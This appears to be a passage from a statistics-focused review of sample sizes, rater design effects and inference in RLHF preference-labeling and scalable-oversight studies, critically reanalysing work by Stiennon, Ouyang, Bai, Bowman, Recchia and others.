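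If 26 of 50 judgments favour the new model, its win rate is 52%, with a 90% confidence interval from about 40% to 64%. The true win rate could easily be more than 5 points from 50%, so the result doesn't show that the models are equal. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin would require the whole interval to fall between 45% and 55%. With fewer than 271 judgments, even an exact tie would fail. To have a 90% chance of passing when the models are equal, researchers need about 1,080 judgments, slightly more than they need to detect a 5-point difference. Muslimani and Taylor's comparison of male and female participants would have failed any reasonable equivalence test.

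The two kinds of test can also disagree in the other direction. With 10,000 judgments, a win rate of 51% is significantly different from 50% but still well inside the 5-point range. Researchers should choose the range before they see the data, because a wide enough range makes almost any result "equivalent".

### Multiple comparisons, flexible analysis and preregistration

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test. If researchers run ten independent tests and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, in this case lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005.

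After the correction, detecting a margin of 0.10 with 90% power takes about 418 judgments instead of 263. With 50 judgments, the smallest significant margin rises from 0.139 to 0.198, and the power to detect a true margin of 0.05 falls from 11% to about 2%. The results that remain significant are also more exaggerated, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* notes for brain-imaging studies. In the cyber security studies, Groß found that significant results from underpowered studies were especially likely to lose significance after correction, while those from adequately powered studies stayed significant.

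Researchers can also make false positives more likely without running a long list of tests. If a learning method counts as successful when either its final score or the area under its learning curve is significantly better, the false-positive rate can be as high as 10%. Checking the data at five equally spaced points, and stopping as soon as the result is significant, gives a rate of about 14%. Decisions about whom to exclude matter most in small samples. Without its best session, the mean reward for Kompatscher and colleagues' group interface would drop from 1,043 to about 880. They kept that session, but a team that found a reason to drop an unusually good or bad one could change its average a great deal.

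Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size, main measure, exclusion rules and planned analysis before they collect data. Readers can then see which results the researchers predicted and which they found later. Groß, for example, registered the cyber security analysis in advance and labelled an unregistered test as exploratory. A registered plan can also permit a one-sided test, which Giner-Sorolla and colleagues recommend when researchers are prepared to draw conclusions in only one direction. For a margin of 0.10, a one-sided test reduces the required sample from 263 judgments to about 214, but the team must then treat a win for the old model as inconclusive.

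Preregistration does not increase the power of an undersized study. A preregistered test with 50 judgments and a true margin of 0.05 still has 11% power, and if it reaches significance, its estimate is too large. But preregistration can make unsuccessful studies easier to find. The winner's curse comes from looking only at significant results, so averaging the estimates from all registered studies would largely avoid it.

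### When a small sample is enough

A large estimated effect isn't enough on its own to justify a small study, though it is the usual defence. The formula does require only about 16 judgments if 90% of them favour the new model, but every significant result from a small study looks large. The lower end of the confidence interval is a better guide. If 45 of 50 independent judgments favour one model, the interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so even its lower end is a strong preference. At 33 wins out of 50, which is just significant on an exact test, the interval extends nearly down to 50%.

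Researchers may also want to show only that something is possible, as with Christiano and colleagues' backflip. Repeating it with 100 more teachers would not change that conclusion. One case is enough if the outcome is unmistakable and is very unlikely to be an accident. Showing that something does not happen is much harder. If ten people use an oversight tool and none is misled, the true rate of being misled could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate a group of ten would include no misled users about 5% of the time.

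Small samples are often good at uncovering unexpected behaviour. If a quarter of users misunderstand an instruction, a study with ten participants has a 94% chance of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects one user in 20, the chance is only 40%. Thomaz and colleagues discovered with only 18 people that human teachers use rewards as advice. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues leave qualitative research out of their advice on sample sizes because its inferences usually don't depend on a sample that represents a population. That reasoning justifies a small sample when the research is meant to produce a hypothesis or a list of problems to fix, but not when someone quotes the percentage of participants who had each problem as an estimate for users in general.

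Within-subject designs have the strongest statistical case. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues point out that a few participants who each supply many measurements can give far more power than many participants who each supply one, because differences between people no longer obscure the comparison. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a person's scores under the two conditions. To match a between-subject study with $N$ people, a within-subject study needs

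$$N \times \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

people. With a correlation of 0.8, 20 people can do the work of 200. This holds if practice and fatigue do not favour one condition, and if the method helps most people by a similar amount. If it raises accuracy by 5 points on average but the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, a study of eight people has a standard error of at least 3.5 points, however many questions each of them answers.

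## Many labels from few raters

The formula for how many judgments a comparison needs assumes that the judgments are independent, but judgments from the same person usually aren't. Someone who likes long answers will tend to keep choosing them, so 40,000 labels from 40 people contain much more information about those 40 people than about anyone else.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike one person's labels are. It is the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between raters. It ranges from 0, where two labels from one rater are no more alike than two from different raters, to 1, where each rater gives the same label every time, so a second label from the same person adds no information.

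Suppose each rater supplies $m$ labels. Each label varies by itself, and it also shares some of its variation with the $m-1$ other labels from the same rater, each of which adds $\rho$ to the total. The variance of the overall average is therefore larger than it would be for independent labels by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information. With 40 raters, 1,000 labels each and $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the 40,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 785.

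| Labels from each of 40 raters | Total labels | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 1.95 | 410 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 5.95 | 672 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 50.95 | 785 |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 500.95 | 798 |

The effective sample size here can't exceed 800, the number of raters divided by $\rho$, however many labels each rater supplies. Recruiting more raters works much better. If 400 raters gave 100 labels each, the total would still be 40,000, but the effective sample size would be about 6,720. According to *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)*, the planners of that national survey similarly reasoned that visiting more places is more efficient than examining more people in each.

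Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard error of the overall win rate from 0.25 points to 1.8. In a comparison of two evenly matched models, this correlation reflects a fairly ordinary amount of disagreement. Raters' personal win rates for the new model have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of raters would choose it between 39% and 61% of the time. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations in practice fall between 0 and 0.20. Those figures describe groups such as students in a seminar, so researchers working with raters should estimate $\rho$ from their own data. If $\rho$ were 0.20, five raters could provide at most the equivalent of 25 independent judgments, however many labels each gave.

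### When the correction is milder

The full correction applies when researchers estimate an average across people, such as how harmful the public would consider an answer. The correction is often much smaller when every rater judges both systems being compared.

Suppose 40 raters score answers from 0 to 100, and each gives 500 scores to each of two models. Some raters are harsher than others, so the raters' averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, and individual scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each model's overall average then has a standard error of about 2.4 points, nearly all of it due to which 40 people took part. But a harsh rater is harsh to both models, so harshness cancels out of the difference between them. Raters still differ in how much they favour one model over the other. If that preference has a standard deviation of 4 points,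 the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. If every rater favoured the new model by the same amount, the standard error would be 0.2 points.

When raters choose directly between two answers, their harshness doesn't affect the data. There is still a design effect because raters differ in which model they prefer, but $\rho$ is likely to be lower than for scores.

A claim about the raters themselves needs no correction. A company that only wants to know what its 40 contractors prefer has already asked all of them. Extra labels also help a reward model learn what those raters want on a wider range of prompts, although labels can repeat information here too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs,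 but the eight pairs of neighbours imply the other 28. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate data, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this.

### Questions are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language experiments in a paper called *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose 50 people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the analysis treats only the people as a sample, a significant result means other people would probably also be faster on these 20 nouns. The researchers want to draw a conclusion about nouns in general, but these 20 may simply be easy ones. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the point to a 1964 paper by Coleman and notes that it may apply equally to faces, voices or logic problems.

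Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which no real effect existed. In extreme cases, the standard tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have, so a nominal rate of 5% would become 50% or more. The corrected tests were very conservative when items varied little, so they would miss real effects.

Raaijmakers and colleagues replied to Clark in 1999. As Schuurman (2011) summarises their argument, the bias depends on researchers drawing the words for each condition at random and independently. In practice, researchers often match the words or rotate the same words through every condition, which removes most of the bias.

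Comparisons of language models usually give both models the same prompts, so a hard prompt is hard for both. But the new model's advantage can still differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a study collects 500 judgments on each of 20 prompts, and the win rate varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even if the win rate on each of those prompts were known exactly, the standard error for prompts in general would be 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. Someone who treated the 10,000 judgments as independent would report 0.5 points. The smaller figure is appropriate only if the conclusion is limited to those 20 prompts, as it might be for a fixed list of safety checks.

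### Models with rater and question effects

Researchers can account for both samples in one analysis. A common model for the probability $p_{ij}$ that rater $i$ prefers the new model's answer to question $j$ is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall preference for the new model, $u_i$ is rater $i$'s extra leaning towards it, and $v_j$ is its extra advantage on question $j$. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ are random effects, which means that the analysis treats the raters' leanings as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide that curve is. It does the same for questions. The uncertainty in $\beta$ then accounts for how other raters and other questions would have given a somewhat different answer.

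The arithmetic is easier to follow with win rates. If $R$ raters all judge the same $Q$ questions, giving $N = RQ$ judgments, then approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_R^2}{R} + \frac{s_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{s_E^2}{N}$$

where $s_R$ and $s_Q$ are the standard deviations of the win rate across raters and questions, and $s_E$ is the leftover noise. Take 40 raters and 100 questions, with standard deviations of 11 and 20 points. The raters contribute about 3.0 to the sum, the questions 4.0 and the noise only 0.5, for a standard error of about 2.7 points. Treating the 4,000 judgments as independent would give 0.8. Collecting repeat judgments from the same people on the same questions would reduce only the smallest of the three terms.

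These models often fail in small studies because a handful of raters gives little information about how much raters vary. Even if each rater's leaning were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between raters would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value with five raters, and from about 0.8 to 1.3 times with 40. Small samples can also hide real variation. If five raters give 20 labels each and the true $\rho$ is 0.05, about one time in four the raters will differ no more than expected from chance alone. The best estimate of the variation between raters is then zero, and the model applies no correction.

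More complex models fail more often. If an experiment has four conditions and each rater may react differently to each, the analysis has to estimate four variances and six correlations for the raters alone. Eight participants are too few to estimate these ten quantities reliably, so the software may stop without finding a best fit or return an implausible correlation of exactly 1. Researchers usually respond by simplifying the model, but if they remove the rater term, the analysis again treats every label as independent.

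A safer fallback is to reduce each rater to a single number, such as a win rate, and run an ordinary t-test on those numbers. With five raters, the average must be 2.78 standard errors from an even split to reach significance, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. This test accounts for the sampling of raters but not the sampling of questions.

### The raters behind three influential papers

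The language-model papers that established RLHF relied on a few dozen people. An early attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had trouble with label quality. Its authors agreed with their hired labelers on only 46% of summarization questions, where guessing would give 25%. They also called it "perilous" to have the people who trained a model evaluate it.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers closely. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT. But for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

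| Paper | Raters | How researchers chose them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | At least 40 | Paid training, then minimum speed and agreement with researchers | 72% with each other, about 73% with researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | Screening test, with soft cutoffs including 75% agreement with researchers | 73% with each other |
| Bai and colleagues | About 20 gave some 80% of the data | Spot-checks of their writing, not their agreement | About 63% with researchers |

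Random choices would produce 50% agreement in each case. The figures are hard to compare across papers because two of the teams selected people for agreeing with them, and agreement depends heavily on the task. Stiennon and colleagues saw rates from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 85% on the easiest. The design effect also can't be worked out from agreement rates, because two raters can disagree about many individual answers and still prefer the new model equally often.

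Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Where they had three labels, taking the majority raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent random errors would produce a similar gain. If each person independently picks the more popular answer 83% of the time, two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three matches a researcher about 78% of the time. If the disagreements had come mostly from comparisons that split people evenly, extra votes would not have helped.

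The work was also unevenly shared. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) used a subset of Stiennon and colleagues' data in which the 40 busiest raters supplied 38,065 training comparisons, and ten of them supplied 61% of these. When shares are unequal, the number of raters in the formula for the ceiling should be replaced by

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of labels from rater $i$. Those 40 people count as at most 24. If 20 of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers gave 80% of the data, the whole pool counts as at most 31, however many others contributed the rest. At $\rho = 0.05$, that limits the effective sample size to about 625 for any average across people, although the paper's datasets contain some 160,000 comparisons.

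Having so many labels per person is useful for modeling individual preferences. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) used 5,373 comparisons from each of the five busiest summarization raters to train personalized reward models, much as Cobot had learned a separate reward for each user.

### What the held-out raters showed

Labelers who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was about seven-eighths as large for the held-out labelers.

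This is good evidence that the model had not overfitted to particular individuals. But the second group came from the same vendors as the first, so the test supports a claim only about similar contractors. The 19 labelers who answered a demographic survey were mostly from the United States, Southeast Asia or Bangladesh, and about three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and said that broader groups of users needed more study.

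The second group had not taken the screening test, but its members agreed with each other more often than the screened labelers did (77% versus 73%). Screening evidently wasn't necessary for agreement, though it may have achieved its other aim of finding people good at spotting sensitive content.

The headline result is also large enough to hold after correcting for the small number of raters. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. If that margin treats judgments as independent, and 40 raters shared the work equally with $\rho = 0.05$, the corrected margin would be about 4 points. That is too wide to distinguish a 52% win rate from an even split, but it makes little difference to one of 85%.

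Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a held-out 5% of their comparisons. Unless such a split also separates the raters, the same people's habits appear in both the training and test data, and predicting those habits raises a reward model's test score.

### Disagreement between raters in recent work

Small pools are still common. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using agents, takes its reference answers from six graduate students, with three more experienced researchers to settle disagreements. For *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a dataset of implicit harm in short videos, the same ten people collected and labelled the videos. Both projects obtained three independent labels per item, which catches individual mistakes but can't correct a view that the whole team shares. This limitation matters more for judgments about implied harm than for *OSReward*,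 where raters usually judge whether an agent completed its task.

Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked rather than from the raters. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reported that crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that when several harm categories could apply to a conversation, annotators were picking just one, which led them to disagree about which category it belonged in. The same paper compared three human raters with three language models, all using the same written definitions. For harassment, the humans were not unanimous on 43 conversations per thousand and the models on 38. The sample had only 392 conversations, so the difference amounts to about two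 conversations.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

A rater may also give different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. They compared the scores one person gave to pairs of very similar items and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100.

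The paper also states that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, nearly three times the overall rate. Both figures can be right only if the raters with the most pairs were much more consistent than the others, or if the median leaves out raters who had no inconsistencies. The overall rate is a safer estimate of how common inconsistency is.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The comparisons came from only three pairs of prompts, so Clark's objection is fairly strong here. The result shows that wording can change a rating a lot, but the 17% is a poor estimate of how often it does.

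For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Consistent raters also tended to give higher harm scores. The paper's abstract says that filtering moves the average rating by over 13 points, but in the body, 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that much.

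Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so the 18.6% figure doesn't show that this share of the original labels was wrong. It is most informative when compared with the share that random removal would reverse. The link between consistency and severity could also be partly an artifact of the scoring, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labelers who agreed least with others, their reward model did not improve.

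Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in ratings was biased towards lower harm ratings, and collecting more labels does not remove a bias. Random noise would average out over many labels, so it would belong in the $s_E^2/N$ term and be the cheapest error to reduce. They also found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against the objection that the raters were careless. Demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation, so a simple screening test would probably not identify the inconsistent raters in advance.

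Some researchers look at inconsistent raters individually before removing them. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of safety ratings for generated images, software flagged people with highly inconsistent ratings. The researchers then read those people's submissions and comments, looking for a reasonable explanation before deciding whose data to discard.

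## Novice and expert participants in assisted-oversight studies

In studies of scalable oversight, participants who already know the answers can be a problem, because their correct answers don't show whether the oversight method works. Researchers who collect preferences worry instead about careless or inconsistent raters.

### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean at least three things in this research. A surgeon knows the subject well enough to grade many answers about surgery without help. A machine-learning researcher knows how models behave, for example that their answers can include invented facts worded with complete certainty. Someone skilled at judging notices gaps in an argument, has a good sense of how sure to be, and checks the claims that matter most. A person can have any one of these kinds of expertise without the others. The ten experts in Kompatscher and colleagues'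 study specialized in reinforcement learning, but people need no special knowledge to see whether a simulated robot has hopped forward.

Sandwiching experiments need participants who lack subject knowledge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues took the design for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model without expert help, and experts check the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if models come to know more than any human specialist, except that in the experiment someone can still check the answers.

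Suppose a participant who would get 84 out of 100 questions right alone gets 86 right with a model's help. The high score shows very little about the oversight method, because the participant could recognise most of the model's mistakes on sight. If someone who would score 50 alone scores 75 with help, most of the added correct answers must have come from the model, and the researcher learns something about how well people can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

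The design limits participants' knowledge of the subject, but not their knowledge of machine learning or their skill at judging. The people who supervise advanced systems may have plenty of both, while crowdworkers who don't know the subject will often lack both. When crowdworkers fail, it therefore remains unclear whether people who knew just as little about the subject, but knew more about machine learning and were better at judging, would have succeeded.

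### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first test of the proposal. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a collection of four-option questions drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals, and its participants lacked knowledge of the subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Its participants lacked only time, because a five-minute limit kept them from reading the whole story.

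Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model, then a different 100 questions alone. They could question the model however they liked and reset the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. After every question, the software showed the correct answer.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
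| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the model's best result, the researchers had it write out its reasoning 20 times and kept the version that a reward model scored highest. Assisted participants still beat that result by about 10 points on both tasks. That lead is probably real. With only 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the assisted averages a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points, depending on how much participants tended to miss the same ones. The paper's largest reported gain, 36 points, comes from comparing participants' combined votes on QuALITY with and without the model. On average, individual participants gained 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU.

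"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" tested novices assisted by a language model, but no experts. Its expert benchmark of 90% for MMLU is a hypothesised score for a committee of specialists, and its 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that assisted novices outperformed the model alone, but only a rough idea of how far they fell short of experts.

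Bowman and colleagues listed six reasons not to conclude that chatting with a model would be good enough to supervise more capable ones. They used a fixed model and unambiguous multiple-choice questions. Such questions are common on the web, so the model had probably trained on similar ones, whereas oversight matters most on unfamiliar work. Simply asking a model may also fail to draw out everything it has learned. They also named the removal of two participants as a weakness.

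Their remaining two caveats concern what participants could know about their own performance. In real oversight, nobody reveals the right answer afterwards, so people must work out whether their method is reliable. The researchers doubted that the feedback taught participants any reusable facts, and accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But feedback can also teach people about the model, and participants learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. By the hundredth question, participants who may have started as novices in machine learning had a good deal of experience with this model.

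They were also overconfident. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

### Removing the two best participants

The participant averages cover four of the five people on each task. Without help, one MMLU participant scored 84% and one QuALITY participant scored 89%, far above their colleagues and above the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because the two probably violated the assumption that participants lack something the model can supply. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

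Restoring the high scorer raises the unassisted MMLU average from 57.2% to

$$\frac{4 \times 57.2 + 84}{5} \approx 62.6\%$$

and the same sum for QuALITY raises it from 48.6% to about 56.7%. The published results omit these two people's assisted scores as well. If help made no difference to them, the average gain would shrink from 18.2 points to 14.6 on MMLU and from 28.2 to 22.6 on QuALITY. To wipe out the MMLU gain, the trivia expert would have had to fall from 84% alone to 11% with the model. The exclusion probably exaggerates the benefit of help, but it can't have created it.

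The exclusion has a larger effect on whom the finding describes. Two of the ten recruits scored too high without assistance to be included, so the results don't show whether the model helped or hindered them. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that leaving such people out makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails, and called the selection effect "real but unavoidable". Other researchers could avoid much of it by screening recruits on separate questions, with a cutoff fixed in advance. In this experiment, participants answered the unassisted questions last, so the problem was discovered only when the data were nearly complete. The scores that identified the outliers were also the baseline for measuring the gain.

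Even without the trivia expert, the MMLU group did not score clearly below the model. The other four participants' unassisted average equaled the model's score when it was asked directly, and their unassisted combined vote matched the model's best result, 66.0%. The people and the model seem to have been good at different questions, so they had a lot to gain from working together.

### Recchia and colleagues' first study

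Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked for subjects that participants would know almost nothing about and settled on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In Study 1, 192 people from the recruitment website Prolific answered one two-option question on each subject, first alone and then again after questioning GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

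They also told their participants about techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for individual facts before an answer. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options, in effect a single round of debate.

Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. Anyone who copied the model's original answer would have scored 75%, significantly more (p = 0.007). People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant overall. An unplanned analysis found that readers of both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, so showing people both arguments is worth testing again.

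The average score doesn't show that some oversight succeeded. The model's original answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. Their overall score of 71% implies that they got about 82% of the other 576 right. So they corrected 72 of the model's answers but missed about 100 questions that they would have got right by copying the model.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had supported the correct answer this time, without contradicting it later. Twelve more involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its responses, or both. By that count, participants overcame about one in five of the model's errors by questioning it.

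The scoring may account for part of the 4-point deficit. An answer counted as correct only if the participant gave it a probability above 50%, so a participant who ended at exactly 50% scored zero. Study 2 gave half credit for these ties. If 8% of final answers were ties, half credit would close the gap, but participants would still do no better than the model.

The researchers also tried to measure skill at judging. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25), more weakly with performance on logical syllogisms (0.15), and not significantly with scores on a set of trick questions or a logic puzzle. But four questions are too few to identify good judges. Participants' scores varied about as much as they would by chance if all 192 were equally able, so even an important skill could easily have shown little correlation with accuracy.

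### The second study and its two waves

For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had conscientiously completed a miniature version of the task. Each participant answered 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. Everyone saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

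The guidance did not help. Participants who received it scored 73%, against 74% for the others (p = 0.19). This null result is more informative than most in small user studies because the difference between the groups has a standard error of only about 1 point. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 3 points worse with guidance to 1 point better. Guidance of this quality was very unlikely to have a worthwhile benefit for similar people answering these questions.

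The quality of the guidance is an important limit on that conclusion. Subject experts examined the 72 suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged only 28 likely to point a novice in a helpful direction. Those 12 questions were also the only ones with an error to catch. Adding participants made the averages precise, but could not make up for having so few model errors.

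Among the 67 people in Wave 1 of recruitment, those with guidance did significantly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), while among the 39 in Wave 2 they did slightly better (75% against 74%, p = 0.54). Between the waves, the researchers introduced a bonus of $15 for each correct answer, let people stop early if more searching seemed pointless, and changed other instructions.

One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish a difference between the two, so they don't show that the bonus removed the harm. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the change in the effect at about 4 points, with a p-value of around 0.07. Even if the change was real, the new payments and the new instructions were introduced together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

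After doing their own research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what people already believe. That is plausible, but some wrong answers may also look right to anyone who spends 20 minutes reading about an unfamiliar area of law. To separate the two explanations, a study would need a large group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

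The researchers also recruited a group that did not see GPT-4's answer, but it had only ten people, who were not randomly assigned. They averaged 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 82%, so seeing the answer could have raised or lowered average scores by several points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw GPT-4's answer. Scores in those groups clustered around 75%, the score for agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Seeing its answer may therefore have raised the scores of weaker participants and lowered those of stronger ones.

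The study offers little direct evidence about subject experts. Of the 116 people in all three groups, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. The main analysis found no significant link between such experience and performance, but it pooled all 48 questions, and a medical background could help directly with only the 12 on surgery.

### Knowing the answer or catching the model out

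Participants beat their model in the first of these two projects but not in the second. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the earlier MMLU participants may have beaten the model partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. People could do this without being able to tell when the model was wrong.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far that strategy could take them. If a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and copies a model with accuracy $m$ on the rest, the expected score is

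$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

Suppose also that people working without the model guess at random when they don't know an answer. On a four-option test, an unassisted score of 57.2% then means they know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the others correctly. The table applies the same reasoning to all three tasks, using the model's accuracy when it is asked directly.

| Task | Share of answers known | Model alone | Score expected from the strategy | Actual assisted score |
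|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 31% | 59% | 72% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | 10% | 75% | 78% | 71% |

On MMLU, the strategy would account for the entire result. On QuALITY, it falls 5 points short, although it would match the actual score if the answers participants got from the model were as accurate as the model's best result on its own. These estimates are generous because they assume that people always recognise what they know and that the model does no worse on the questions they don't know. They show that the strategy could have been sufficient, but not that anyone used it.

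The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve. It beats the model by $k(1-m)$, so a participant who knows 43% of the answers gains 18 points over a model that scores 57% but only 4 points over one that scores 90%. If this is how Bowman and colleagues' participants succeeded, their advantage would nearly disappear with a model that already answered most questions correctly.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the original conversations for evidence of this strategy. On MMLU, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). A second dataset from the same team had a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8 (p < 0.001). This fits the idea that participants answered quickly when they knew the answer and turned to the model when they didn't. On QuALITY, message count and correctness were not significantly related in either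 dataset, and Recchia and colleagues concede that their explanation does not cover that task.

Longer conversations with the model could have lower accuracy even if questioning it works well, because participants may send more messages when a question is hard. Suppose participants get 60 easy questions right 95% of the time after one message, while five messages raise their accuracy on 40 hard questions from 40% to 60%. Long conversations would then have much lower accuracy than short ones, even though every long conversation improved the participant's chance of answering correctly. To separate the effect of questioning from that of difficulty, researchers would need to compare conversations of different lengths about equally difficult questions, or randomly assign participants to send more or fewer messages.

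The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. They treat about 400 conversations as independent, although the original ones came from four people who all answered the same 100 questions. A design effect of about 1.6 would make the original MMLU result non-significant. The result from the second dataset would remain significant even with a design effect of about 6, so the pattern is probably real, whatever its cause.

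Participants most likely combined their own knowledge with some checking, though the proportions can't be determined from these data. They sent an average of four or five messages about each question they got right, which a person who already knew the answer would have little reason to do. In their notes, they also describe asking about each option separately and checking the model's quotations against the story.

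### Whether this was a failed replication

In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues used a procedure similar to Bowman and colleagues', but changed so much that calling the result a "failed replication" would be misleading. The most important change was that they deliberately tested participants who knew fewer of the answers. By the estimate above, Bowman's participants knew about 43% of the MMLU answers, while Recchia's knew about 10% of the answers to their questions. Recchia's participants also worked with a model that was right 75% of the time, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

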